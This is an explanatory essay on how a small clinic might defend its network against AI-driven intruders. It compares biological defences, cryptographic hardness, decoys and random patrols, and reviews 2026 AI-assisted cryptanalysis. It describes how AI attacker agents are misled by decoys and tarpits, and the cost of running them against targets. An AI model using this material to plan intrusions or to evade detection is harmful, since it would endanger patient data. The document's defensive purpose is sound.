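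Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, studied cuckoos and drongos in Zambia. Cuckoo eggs there cover the full range of drongo patterns. A statistical model that sorted eggs by colour and pattern identified the species correctly only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. The researchers sometimes overlooked a cuckoo egg until it hatched.

Lund and colleagues replaced one egg in each of 114 drongo nests with another drongo's egg, usually choosing a close match. The drongos rejected 76 of the replacements. The researchers used these results to calculate how the chance of rejection depends on how much two eggs' patterns differ, then simulated 1,000 random pairings of real cuckoo and drongo eggs.

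| Eggs in the simulation | Cuckoo eggs that drongos would reject |
|---|---|
| Real eggs, which vary in both species | 93.7% |
| Every bird lays the average egg of its species | 35.9% |

The exact percentages are uncertain, because Lund and colleagues had only 28 cuckoo eggs and their model explained about 30% of the variation in the drongos' decisions. But the large gap between the two results is good evidence that variety protects the drongos. Their defence also produces false alarms, and in six of the experiments they threw out one of their own eggs.

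The cuckoos have, in effect, learned the whole range of possible egg signatures, but they still usually fail because they can't tell which one a particular nest requires. This fits Kerckhoffs's rule that a defense should hold even when the attacker knows everything about it except the secret key. Of all the biological cases, this one best supports relying on random secrets against an attacker that can imitate almost anything.

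A cuckoo cannot change its egg after looking into a nest, but an intruder that has read the clinic director's emails can copy the director's style before sending a false order. A signature protects the clinic only if an intruder can't see it first, as with a random code word that the director and the bank agree on in person.

Repeated attempts weaken this defence too. If a cuckoo lays 20 eggs a year and each has a 6.3% chance of acceptance, the chance that drongos accept at least one is

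1 − 0.937²⁰ ≈ 73%.

After allowing for nests lost to other causes, Lund and colleagues estimate that each female cuckoo produces about one surviving chick every four years. Cuckoos are still fairly common. A cuckoo loses one of its few eggs when an attempt fails, whereas an AI agent can often try again with almost no loss.

### Bacteria against a virus that adapts

Viruses that infect bacteria can adapt within days. Many bacteria defend themselves with CRISPR, an immune system that stores short pieces of virus DNA and destroys any virus containing a matching piece. A virus can often escape by changing a single letter of its DNA.

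van Houte, Ekroth and colleagues (2016), in *The diversity-generating benefits of a prokaryotic adaptive immune system*, collected 48 strains of a bacterium, all immune to the same virus but generally through different stored pieces. They exposed the strains to the virus one at a time and in mixtures of 6, 12, 24 and 48. Every culture also contained bacteria with an altered surface that kept the virus out.

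When the virus faced one CRISPR strain at a time, it overcame 43 of the 48 strains within two days, and virus levels stayed high in 44 cultures. When all 48 strains were mixed, the virus quickly died out every time. The researchers found no virus that had overcome any of the strains in the mixtures of 24 or 48 strains.

A simplified model shows why mixing helps. Suppose there are n equally common strains, and a virus can infect k of them. Each successful infection releases b new viruses, and each failed one destroys the virus. If a virus meets a bacterium at random, the average number of new viruses it leaves is

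kb/n.

The virus can spread only if this is more than one. Suppose b is 20. In a mixture of six strains, a virus that has overcome one strain leaves 3.3 new viruses on average and spreads. In a mixture of 48, it leaves 0.4 and dies out, probably before it can acquire the further mutations it needs. *Epidemiological and evolutionary consequences of different types of CRISPR-Cas systems* describes simulations with a similar threshold of diversity, above which the virus is likely to go extinct.

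The model depends on failed infections destroying the virus. An attack program that fails on one machine can try the next, so 48 kinds of machine may only slow it down. Diversity would protect machines more like it protects bacteria if a failed attack set off an alarm and led to the intruder's removal.

Van Houte and colleagues also tested a virus with an extra gene that disables CRISPR itself, and it persisted no matter how many strains there were. The strains stored different pieces of DNA but all relied on the same CRISPR machinery, so the one gene worked against all of them. The clinic would have the same weakness if its computers all had different memory layouts but accepted the same administrator password.

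The protection can fade, as Watson, Capria and colleagues (2024) later found in *CRISPR-Cas in Pseudomonas aeruginosa provides transient population-level immunity against high phage exposures*. They let bacteria acquire their own immunity over 30 days. By the second day, each population had about 16,000 different sets of stored DNA. When the researchers added more virus on day five, the virus died out, but when they added it on day ten, it survived until the end of the experiment.

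The populations still had thousands of different sets on day ten, but only about a quarter of the bacteria were immune through CRISPR. Bacteria with altered surfaces had largely replaced the CRISPR-immune ones, and the virus could reproduce in the few bacteria that had no protection. In a shorter experiment, the virus sometimes died out even when the researchers added it on day ten. For the clinic, the number of different configurations may matter less than whether any machines are unprotected.

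### Prey that flee at random

A predator can also adjust during the attack. In *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics* (Szopa-Comley and Ioannou, 2022), 28 predatory fish, tested one at a time, each had up to 20 chances to chase artificial prey moved by a robot. The prey fled in a straight line when a fish came within 27 centimetres. It always fled at the same angle to the fish's approach for some fish, and at a random angle each time for the others.

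The fish that faced predictable prey learned its escape angles. They approached fastest when they expected the prey to flee directly away from them, because prey fleeing that way took longest to catch. The fish that faced random prey couldn't do this, so they approached at a medium speed and accelerated harder when the prey fled at a sharp angle. On average, they caught the prey as quickly as the other fish did.

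The prey fled in random directions, so the fish couldn't predict their direction, but the fish could see where they went and follow. Von Neumann's guarantee doesn't apply here, because the fish could respond after the prey had randomly chosen a direction. An intruder that can find the clinic's records server within a minute of each move is in much the same position.

Szopa-Comley and Ioannou suggest that escaping in a random direction may work better against predators that strike from ambush, which can't easily correct their aim. Prey that kept turning at random might also be harder to catch than prey that chose one random direction. The extra acceleration may have tired the fish, and in the wild that could lead a predator to hunt something else. Extra effort is usually too small a burden on an AI agent to make it switch targets.

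### Losses a clinic cannot afford

Prey species often survive despite losing many of their members. The volunteers in the grasshopper experiment found most of the insects but seldom wiped out a group. That outcome is a success for the group because the survivors can breed. Whether a similar outcome would be a success for the clinic depends on what it wants to protect.

Suppose the clinic keeps 12 copies of its patient records, and an intruder has an independent chance p of finding each one. The chance that it finds and destroys all 12 is p¹², and the chance that it finds and steals at least one is 1 − (1 − p)¹².

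| Chance of finding each copy | All 12 destroyed | At least one stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4% | Almost 100% |
| 20% | 1 in 240 million | 93% |
| 5% | Practically zero | 46% |

Spreading copies around therefore helps keep the records available but makes them harder to keep secret. The middle column is also too optimistic, because real losses are rarely independent. The volunteers found 70% of the grasshoppers, which would have wiped out 1.4% of the groups if each find were independent. They actually wiped out 14%, probably because some people searched better than others and some groups were easier to see. Similarly, an intruder with the password to the backup system might find every copy at once.

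### Life and dinner

Natural selection tends to improve rabbits' defences more strongly than foxes' hunting, because a rabbit that fails to escape dies, while the fox that fails to catch it only misses a meal. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs called this the life-dinner principle in 1979, and it helps to explain how prey keep up with cleverer predators.

The clinic seems to be in the rabbit's position, because it could lose far more from a breach than the intruder would lose from a failed attack. But high stakes make rabbits faster only because the slow ones die before they can breed. Clinics don't inherit their defences from the clinics that escaped attack, and one with a great deal to lose may still have only one technician. Attackers can also improve without succeeding, because AI companies make their models more capable for other reasons.

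In nature too, the side with more at stake can lose. Drongos reject most of the cuckoo's eggs, even though the cuckoo has more to lose. A cuckoo that never fools a drongo leaves no descendants, whereas a drongo that is fooled may breed successfully another year.

### What predators cannot do

Predators with a search image for common prey overlook rare prey because their attention is limited. An attacker using AI can run several agents at once and assign each a different kind of machine to look for. Searching for four kinds of machine would then cost more, but no agent would have to divide its attention. This removes much of the benefit that Karpestam and colleagues attribute to mixed groups.

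A jay also can't copy its search image to other jays. Some animals learn by watching one another, but each still has to learn for itself, so a rare moth may be safe from most birds in a wood even after one has learned to see it. Attackers can share what they know almost immediately, as when the Rouxii models received a written explanation of the signs of a decoy. A new kind of decoy may therefore lose its advantage as soon as somebody publishes a description of it.

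Predators' senses also change slowly. Troscianko and colleagues note that shore crabs have to hide from birds that probably see four primary colours, fish that mostly see two or three, and catsharks that see only one. Hiding from all of them is difficult, but their eyes stay much the same for many generations of crabs. An AI attacker can get a new tool overnight, and the tool may measure something the decoy's maker never thought to disguise, such as how long a machine takes to reply. The virus that gained a gene against CRISPR resembles such an attacker more closely than any jay or cuckoo does.

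Defenders can also change their defences in ways that prey cannot. A drongo lays eggs with the same pattern all its life, but the clinic can replace a leaked password in minutes. A moth population's patterns change only as the moths with poor camouflage die, whereas the clinic can change its defences after hearing about an attack on another clinic, if that clinic noticed and reported it.

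## Whether the cost of computation favours the defender

An extra bit in a secret key doubles the time an attacker needs to guess it, whereas an extra spot on a moth's wing makes a bird's search only slightly harder. The clinic can add that bit with almost no effort. This is an extreme case of cost asymmetry, where a defensive step takes far less work than it forces on the attacker. Puzzles and time-wasting traps create a weaker asymmetry because they multiply the attacker's work by a fixed amount, which an attacker with more resources can handle. A defender can also have an advantage in money, if setting up a decoy costs less than running an attack. Only exponential growth in the attacker's work would let a poor defender stay ahead of a rich attacker indefinitely, and in 2026 AI systems began finding weaknesses in the mathematics behind that growth.

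### Keys that outgrow the search

A key of k random bits has 2ᵏ possible values, so an attacker that tries them one by one needs about 2ᵏ⁻¹ guesses on average.

| Key length | A trillion guesses a second | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 10 hours | 0.04 seconds |
| 80 bits | 19,000 years | 7 days |
| 100 bits | 20 billion years | 20,000 years |
| 128 bits | 5 billion billion years | 5 trillion years |

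If an attacker has no better method than guessing the key, a defender can offset an r-fold increase in the attacker's speed by adding log₂ r bits to the key. Twenty more bits offset a millionfold increase, so wealth and hardware matter very little. The table's figures depend on guessing being the attacker's best method, which nobody has proved for most encryption.

### Stretching a short secret

The clinic's reception computers have to find the records server after each hourly move. If the server announced each new address over the network, an intruder could overhear it. The technician can instead give all the machines the same short random secret, called a seed, and let each one calculate the address from the seed and the time. (An intruder that takes over a reception computer still gets the seed.)

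The calculation needs a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) uses multiplication as an example. A computer can multiply two large primes instantly, but recovering them from the product is difficult. Cryptographers can use any one-way function to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a seed into a long sequence whose next bit no efficient program can predict noticeably better than chance.

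The generator adds no uncertainty beyond that in its seed. Suppose the technician, who watches the patient records three nights in four, draws the rota using a generator with a 256-bit seed. An intruder that learns each night's choice afterwards gains about 0.81 bits of information a night. After about 316 nights, the past rota would typically fit only one seed. With unlimited computing power, the intruder could find that seed and predict every later night. A real intruder can't search 2²⁵⁶ seeds, so the rota still looks random to it.

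Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, proved that the amount of randomness a player needs depends on whether computing power is limited. They studied zero-sum games, such as matching pennies, that two players repeat n times. If computing power is unlimited, balanced play requires a number of truly random bits that grows in proportion to n. If it is limited and one-way functions exist, a short random seed is enough. If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient opponent can always beat the value of the game against a player who is short of random bits. The opponent works out the player's hidden randomness from past moves, predicts the next move, and plays the best reply. Hubáček and colleagues showed that the opponent's gain is not negligible, but left open how large it could be.

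Von Neumann's guarantee therefore depends on an unproved assumption once the defender uses a short seed. The technician can avoid the assumption by tossing two coins a night and watching billing only if both land heads, since no advance in mathematics would help an attacker predict the tosses. The one-time pad avoids the assumption too, but a clinic that sends 10 gigabytes of scans a day would have to deliver 10 gigabytes of pad by hand each day. So most institutions use short keys for almost everything and rely on the assumption that certain problems are hard to solve.

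### Wrong keys that give plausible answers

Ari Juels and Thomas Ristenpart proposed honey encryption in 2014 for data protected by weak passwords. Suppose the technician encrypts the clinic's bank card number with a four-digit PIN, and an intruder steals the file. Under ordinary encryption, a wrong PIN produces gibberish, so the intruder can try all 10,000 PINs in moments and keep the one result that looks like a card number.

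Honey encryption first converts the card number into a string of bits, using a code in which every possible string stands for some valid card number. It then encrypts the string. Decrypting with a wrong PIN gives a different string, which stands for another valid card number. The intruder ends up with up to 10,000 plausible card numbers, and extra computing power doesn't help it choose. It would have to test them with the bank, where a run of failures could raise an alarm.

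Outside knowledge weakens this protection. If the intruder has seen the last four digits on a receipt, only about one of the fakes will also match. Honey encryption also needs a good statistical model of the data, which is easy to build for card numbers but hard for medical notes. An AI that knew more medicine than the designer might notice that a fake patient's drugs didn't suit the diagnosis, which is the same weakness that other decoys have.

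### Puzzles and tarpits

In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested discouraging junk mail by making people solve a small computing puzzle for every email they sent. A website can use this kind of puzzle, called a proof of work, to slow down password guessing. It sends each visitor a random number, and the visitor must find a second number so that putting both through a one-way function gives a result starting with 20 zero bits. This takes the visitor about a million tries, but the website can check the answer with one calculation.

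Each extra zero doubles the visitor's work, so the work grows exponentially, as in a key search. But honest visitors have to solve the puzzle too, so the slowest patient's phone limits how hard the clinic can make it. Suppose a puzzle takes one second on an ordinary processor. An intruder trying a million passwords would need 278 hours of processor time, which costs about $14 at 5 cents an hour, and a thousand processors would finish in 17 minutes. A puzzle 100 times harder would cost the intruder $1,400, and each patient would wait well over a minute to log in.

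Traps that waste an attacker's time don't burden honest users, but their effect is also limited. In Roh and colleagues' experiment, deceptive pages took two to four seconds to respond, a delay known as a tarpit. Waiting costs an AI attacker very little, because model providers charge mainly for the text a model processes. Traps that keep the model working cost the attacker more, and Tracebit's misleading material raised the cost of a successful attack 23-fold. An attacker could cancel even that increase by using a cheaper model. In AISI's figures, one long attempt cost 71 times as much with Claude Opus as with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper model may also fail more often.

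### The price of a decoy and the price of an attack

The decoy plans that Roh and colleagues tested cost $2.0 to $2.4 per application. That is at most a seventieth of the cost of the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy ($168), but about twice the cost of an attempt on one of AISI's ranges with DeepSeek V4-Pro ($1.19). The targets also differed, so these figures can't show whether attack or defence costs less.

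The $2 covers only the AI planners. It leaves out:

- the servers that run an isolated copy of each application
- the technician's time to install the system, test it and answer its alarms
- new plans whenever the application changes
- the harm done if the system mistakes a doctor for an intruder.

The price of an attack also leaves out the attacker's own servers, the skilled work that went into its tools, and the risk of arrest. It can also be too high, since some criminals run their agents on stolen accounts, and an exploit that works on one clinic may work on a hundred others at almost no extra cost.

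The defender also has to pay for every application, including the ones nobody attacks. If the clinic had 30 applications and planned new decoys for each one every month at $2.40 a time, it would spend $864 a year. That is affordable, and the basic version of the defence makes no further AI calls during an attack. The extended version uses an AI model to add decoys while the attack is under way, at a median of $1.8 to $1.9 per attacked run. An intruder with a cheap model could therefore make the clinic spend more than the intruder does by attacking repeatedly. Roh and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions on the measures that could still separate them in the ARTEX runs, so the clinic might do better to use the basic version.

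Decoys are worth buying if they reduce the clinic's expected losses by more than they cost. For example, if the whole system cost £10,000 a year and a breach would cost £300,000, the system would have to lower the yearly chance of a breach by more than 3.3 percentage points to pay for itself. The attacker's costs matter to this decision only if the clinic hopes to deter the attacker.

### Faster factoring

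Cryptography gives the clinic a much larger advantage if the problems it relies on are as hard as they are believed to be. The best-known is factoring, which RSA encryption depends on. An RSA user publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the user's messages and forge the user's signature.

The public factoring record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu announced that he had factored an 862-bit number, as Cook (2026) reported in *New RSA number factored*. Sixteen days later, Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the factors of an 896-bit number, which he had found with Claude's help. The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (one graphics processor running for 30 years), according to Eisele (2026) in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. Claude had adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs,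 rather than discovering a new way to factor.

For the best method in public use, the number field sieve, the work needed to factor a number N grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

This is much slower growth than 2ᵏ. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that breaking a 2048-bit key, the common standard, would take about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit record. The longer key has 1,152 more bits, so the user has to add about 33 bits on average to double the attacker's work. Adding one bit to a randomly chosen key for an ordinary cipher has the same effect.

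| RSA key | Work compared with the 896-bit record | GPU-years at the same efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 |
| 1024 bits | About 30 | About 900 |
| 2048 bits | About 35 billion | About a trillion |

These figures are rough because the formula leaves out memory and the stages that are hard to divide among machines. Still, a company with 10,000 GPUs might factor a 1024-bit key in about a month, but nobody could factor a 2048-bit key this way.

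In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, further weakened 1024-bit RSA by reducing the computation needed to forge signatures and to factor keys of that size (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure. A clinic with old equipment that still uses 1024-bit keys has good reason to replace them now.

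Better engineering alone is a manageable threat. If AI reduced the computation needed for factoring a thousandfold, RSA users could restore their lead by adding a few hundred bits to a 2048-bit key. A new mathematical method could change how that computation grows with key length, and then there might be no practical key long enough.

### A new attack on lattices

AI found a method of that kind for another family of problems, but nobody can use it yet. A large quantum computer could factor RSA keys quickly, so the US standards agency NIST has approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Several of them rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The attacker's task is roughly to find the grid point closest to a given position. Some schemes use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern allows shorter keys and faster calculations.

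On 30 November, Anthropic published an AI-discovered quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. Outside cryptographers assessed it the same day in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). As the size n of the structured parts grows, the computation the algorithm needs grows as n to the power of a multiple of log n, far more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

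A faster attack algorithm can greatly reduce the protection a defender gains from a larger key. In a simplified comparison, if an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, where n is the key length, raising n from 256 to 512 raises the work from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² steps. If a faster attack takes n to the power of log₂ n steps, the same change raises the work only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, even though the defender does the same extra computation to use the larger key.

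The actual attack is much slower than these numbers suggest, because it has an enormous fixed overhead. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the NIST standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Previously known attacks are much faster but still far out of reach. Both standards also keep n at 256 and increase security by adding more structured parts, so they don't grow in the way that most favours the new attack. The security firm Trail of Bits advised users to change nothing for now, because a mistake made in a hurry would be more dangerous than the attack (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

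The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was less comfortable, writing just before the paper came out that nobody could consider these structured problems hard for quantum computers any longer, and that researchers often manage to reduce large fixed overheads (Aaronson, 2026, *Now It Can Be Told*). In 2022 he had wondered why the designers didn't accept longer keys in exchange for lattices with less structure. The structure saved some computing but gave attackers a pattern to exploit. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the case for using them.

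### Weaknesses without a name

On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed potentially more serious weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies made the findings separately while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected schemes and are withholding their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and do not threaten NIST's post-quantum standards.

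The companies are responding by moving faster to post-quantum cryptography. This suggests, but doesn't confirm, that the weak schemes are among those it replaces, such as RSA or the elliptic-curve systems that secure most web connections. Both companies now plan to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, so they evidently take the problem seriously.

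| Scheme | What AI changed in 2026 | Known practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, 896 bits | Faster software | An attacker can factor a key with about 30 GPU-years of work |
| RSA, 1024 bits | Cheaper forgery and factoring | Unsafe against a well-funded attacker |
| RSA, 2048 bits or more | No published break | None |
| ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FN-DSA (structured lattices) | A quantum attack that scales better | None at the sizes in use |
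| Unstructured lattices | No better attack, and stronger theory | None |
| The schemes in the joint statement | Undisclosed weaknesses | No immediate threat, according to the companies |
| One-time pad | Nothing | None |

The US National Security Agency had called on 2 December for a faster transition. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser responded two days later, before the joint statement, which cites her. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argued that the foundations of digital security are not crumbling. She wants researchers to disclose dangerous findings carefully but not to slow down, because rivals could make the same discoveries. She also expects AI to help find the limits of what attackers can do. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument about rivals doesn't depend on that, since two laboratories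 had found weaknesses independently.

### What a hardness assumption is worth

The most confident case for relying on hard problems predates these results. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, written in 2025, argues that hard problems limit every solver, however clever, and that engineers should use them to build barriers around AI. The RAND researchers' hypothesis about limits on a superintelligence is similar. A proof that a problem is hard would apply to any attacker, but cryptographers have no such proof for the problems they use, only a long record of failed attempts to solve them. Most of those attempts were by people, so the record is weaker evidence about what an AI that is better at mathematics could do.

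In October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that a standard logic puzzle takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. The practical effect was tiny. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is no different from trying every answer unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. But the refutation led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices, at least in theory.

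AI can also prove that problems are hard. In November, models from Anthropic and then OpenAI proved a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that researchers had long treated as a warm-up for it (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Their result doesn't show that one-way functions exist, and even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't, because a problem can be hard in the worst case but easy for most of the keys that people use.

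Pseudorandom generators rest on a safer assumption than public-key encryption does. Public-key encryption lets strangers communicate without sharing a secret beforehand, which requires a problem with a shortcut that only the key's owner knows. Such problems have a lot of structure, and the results on RSA and lattices exploited it. Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI mathematics might break this kind of encryption. A pseudorandom generator needs only a one-way function, with no shortcut for anyone, so its designers can scramble the seed as messily as they like. The clinic's hourly address could stay unpredictable after a breakthrough that exposed its web traffic, provided the technician installed the seed by hand instead of sending it over the web.

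A failed attack by a strong AI is useful evidence too. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a scheme has a weakness an AI could find, and a thorough search would find it 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a weakness falls to

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1%.

The numbers are invented, but they show why CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which schemes withstood the attempts and how much effort they spent. Such findings would reassure defenders only until somebody has a better model.

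Defenders can also avoid depending on one assumption. If the clinic draws two sequences from unrelated generators with separate seeds and adds them together, as Alice adds her message to the pad, an intruder has to break both generators to predict the result. CIRG recommends combining encryption schemes in a similar way, and using systems that let users replace a broken scheme quickly.

How long a secret has to last matters as much as the mathematics protecting it. An attacker gains nothing by working out next year where the clinic's server was this afternoon, and if the technician installs a new seed every month, one that is stolen or worked out soon becomes useless. But patient records stay sensitive for a lifetime, so an intruder can copy them in encrypted form today and keep them in case someone better at mathematics later breaks the encryption.

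## Whether institutions can stay unpredictable

A random guard works only if the clinic's technician actually chooses at random, keeps each choice secret, and continues to do both for years. Someone also has to maintain any decoys for just as long. An institution can fail at any of these tasks even if no attacker does anything clever.

### Choosing at random in one's head

Psychologists have been asking people to behave randomly for about a century, and people keep failing in similar ways. According to *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), they switch too often between outcomes, avoid long runs and even out how often each outcome appears. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) cites evidence that professional decision-makers are also reluctant to pick the same option several times in a row, even when it is correct each time.

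In *Predicting human-generated bitstreams using classical and quantum models*, Bocharov, Freedman and colleagues (2020) asked 34 volunteers to produce 1,000 zeros and ones as randomly as they could. Software predicted the next digit correctly about 64% of the time, which in matching pennies would earn an attacker 28p a round. For a handful of people, no program did better than a coin toss. Others played for pretend money against a program that tried to predict them, and seeing their gains and losses didn't make them noticeably less predictable.

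The programs worked best after studying 100 to 150 of a person's earlier choices. An intruder that finishes in hours could still learn the technician's habits if last year's nightly rota is in the shared calendar, because that rota records 365 choices. Without past records, the intruder would have to watch for more than three months to collect enough choices.

Habits also differ from person to person. In *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation*, Schulz, Baier and colleagues (2021) had 115 people say 300 random digits aloud, then do it again 40 minutes later. Their method would rate two sequences from the same person as more alike than two from different people 96.5% of the time. It worked about as well on 20 people who came back after a week.

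A single habit can cancel the whole benefit of random guarding. The technician should watch the patient records three nights in four, whatever happened the night before. Suppose the technician gets that proportion right but never watches billing two nights running, because it doesn't feel random. To keep its share at one night in four, billing must then follow one in three of the nights spent on the records. An intruder that knows the habit and last night's choice can exploit it:

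| Last night the technician watched | Chance of watching the records tonight | Intruder's best target | Average loss (£000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Certain | Billing | 100 |
| Records | 2/3 | Records | 100 |

A properly random rota would limit the average loss to 75. With the habit, the clinic does no better than if the technician watched the records every night.

Some people may become less predictable when an opponent exploits their habits. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa, 2026) analysed 108 rock-paper-scissors matches among nine people. When one player started countering the other's favourite move, the other's choices tended to become more varied. Most sequences were still no more complex than the most complex ones people had produced against a computer choosing at random. The technician can't rely on this effect, because an intruder has no reason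 to reveal that it has spotted a habit until it attacks. The technician can instead use dice, coins or cards, as Kim and colleagues note people have long done when they wanted randomness.

### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

The police at Los Angeles airport used software to make their checkpoints and patrols unpredictable. They couldn't check every car or patrol every terminal, and their chief, James Butts, believed that terrorists might watch a target for 18 to 36 months before attacking, according to Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008). In August 2007 they began using a program called ARMOR to choose when and where to set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and in November they began using it for dog patrols too.

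In *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, Pita, Jain and colleagues explain how they built ARMOR. The system treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker learns the police's probabilities but not the schedule drawn for that day. It allows for several types of attacker, such as terrorists, drug smugglers and petty criminals, and weights each type by how likely the police are to face it. Safety experts at the airport helped set each target's value, which reflected how many people an attack might kill. An officer starts with a blank schedule and presses a button labelled "randomize".

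Officers can override the schedule, and ARMOR warns them if a change might make it worse. They need this option because the program doesn't account for every practical constraint. But if they always move the dawn checkpoint to a more convenient hour, they put a human habit back into the schedule. Pita and colleagues claim only that ARMOR makes the best use of a fixed number of officers and dogs, and only if the values in the model are accurate.

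It is much harder to tell whether ARMOR prevented any attacks. Suppose terrorists would attack the airport once every 20 years on average, and ARMOR halved that rate. The chance of a six-month trial without an attack would rise only from 97.5% to 98.8%, so the absence of an attack is almost no evidence either way. The police were very pleased with the system, and *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that they seized significantly more guns and drugs after they began using it. This suggests the checkpoints surprised some smugglers, but officers may also have searched more cars or worked harder while the project was new.

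Other US agencies adopted similar programs for air marshals and Coast Guard patrols. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) says evaluations of such systems "could be quite limited", but describes controlled field experiments with a later system on the Los Angeles Metro. That system was partly meant to deter fare dodgers, who are common enough to count. Intrusion attempts on clinics' networks are also constant, unlike attacks on airports, so a group of clinics could compare random rotas with fixed ones and learn within a year or two which work better.

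### The British trials of decoys

The UK's NCSC has been testing decoys in real organisations and published its first lessons in *Cyber deception trials* on 15 December 2025. The work involved 121 organisations, 14 companies that sell deception products, and 10 product trials, in settings ranging from cloud services to industrial equipment.

ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports that most of the organisations in the trials thought decoys could be valuable, particularly for detecting new kinds of attack. But there were few measurements of results, such as how many intrusions the decoys caught or how much sooner they caught them. The trials are therefore better evidence that organisations like decoys than that decoys protect them.

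The NCSC also found that badly configured decoys can miss an intruder, give the owner false confidence, or open a new way in. Organisations have to keep adjusting decoys as their networks change. Many organisations didn't know where to start, and sellers used the same words for different things. The NCSC still plans much wider use of decoys. Its targets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, include 20,000 simple decoys inside organisations' networks, 200,000 in cloud services, and two million honeytokens.

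About 90% of the organisations preferred not to advertise that they use deception. The NCSC thinks they may be missing an opportunity, because some evidence suggests that attackers lose confidence when they know decoys are in use. Andy Smith of the decoy company Tracebit makes the same argument in SC Media UK's *CISA Wants CNI Firms To Use Cyber Decoys*. He says attackers who find a password have to consider whether using it will expose them, and he expects AI models to hesitate too because they learned from human behaviour.

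In the Tularosa study, warning attackers about decoys seemed to help only when decoys were present, so the clinic has some reason to announce its decoys if it has them. It shouldn't name the brand, because an attacker would then know what signs to look for. Clinics without decoys can make the same announcement, but if enough of them do, attackers will learn to ignore it. A national scheme could make the bluff more believable, because an intruder couldn't tell which clinics had received some of the two million honeytokens.

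### The first American guide

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its first guidance on decoys on 16 September 2026. The agency's Chris Butera calls decoys a "very low-cost" way to detect someone who is already inside, and recommends them especially to operators of essential services that are short of staff and money (Starks, 2026, *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers*).

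*CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agency's voluntary 22-page guide, which puts honeytokens before honeypots because it rates honeypots as more complex to run. The guide's main example is a fake file in a shared project folder. Organisations can often create and monitor such fakes with security software they already own or with free tools. CISA advises organisations to leave more ambitious projects, such as luring intruders into a fake system to study them, until they have isolated equipment and staff who can manage the legal risks.

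Even inexpensive decoys take effort to set up and run. Zorz (2026), in *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys*, reports that the guide expects a good tripwire to suit the attackers the organisation is likely to face, stand apart from normal activity, work with existing monitoring, and come with a clear response plan. The guide also recommends mapping likely attacks against existing defences and testing the decoys with mock attacks. Its example is a medium-sized water company, which probably has more people to do this than the clinic.

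### Attention as the scarce resource

In *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, Lenny Zeltser (2026), a security specialist and self-described fan of deception, doubts that it will become standard practice this time either. He argues that adoption depends mainly on how much attention defenders can spare. He hasn't seen any major security framework, contract or insurance policy that requires decoys, so they lose out to measures that are required. A Forrester analyst said in 2018 that companies saw deception as "something else on their network that they have to deal with". Larger firms bought four of five leading deception companies on a 2021 list, and some now include decoys as one feature among many.

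That history fits Zeltser's explanation, but it would look much the same if customers had tried decoys and found them disappointing. The shortage of measured results that the NCSC noticed makes it hard to tell which explanation is right. Both are probably partly true, since a decoy that nobody has time to maintain is of little use.

Decoys do make alarms quicker to assess. In an example from FDD (2021), a US research institute, a security team has to investigate odd activity on Smith's account, but can respond at once to an alert about Jones, because the company has no Jones and the account is a decoy. But the team has to spend time setting up and maintaining the Jones account even when there are no alarms. If the clinic had 50 honeytokens and the technician spent ten minutes checking each one every three months, the checks would take 33 hours a year, nearly a full working week.

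Zeltser suggests adding decoys to projects that already have people's attention. For example, a technician replacing the clinic's passwords could plant a few fake ones at the same time.

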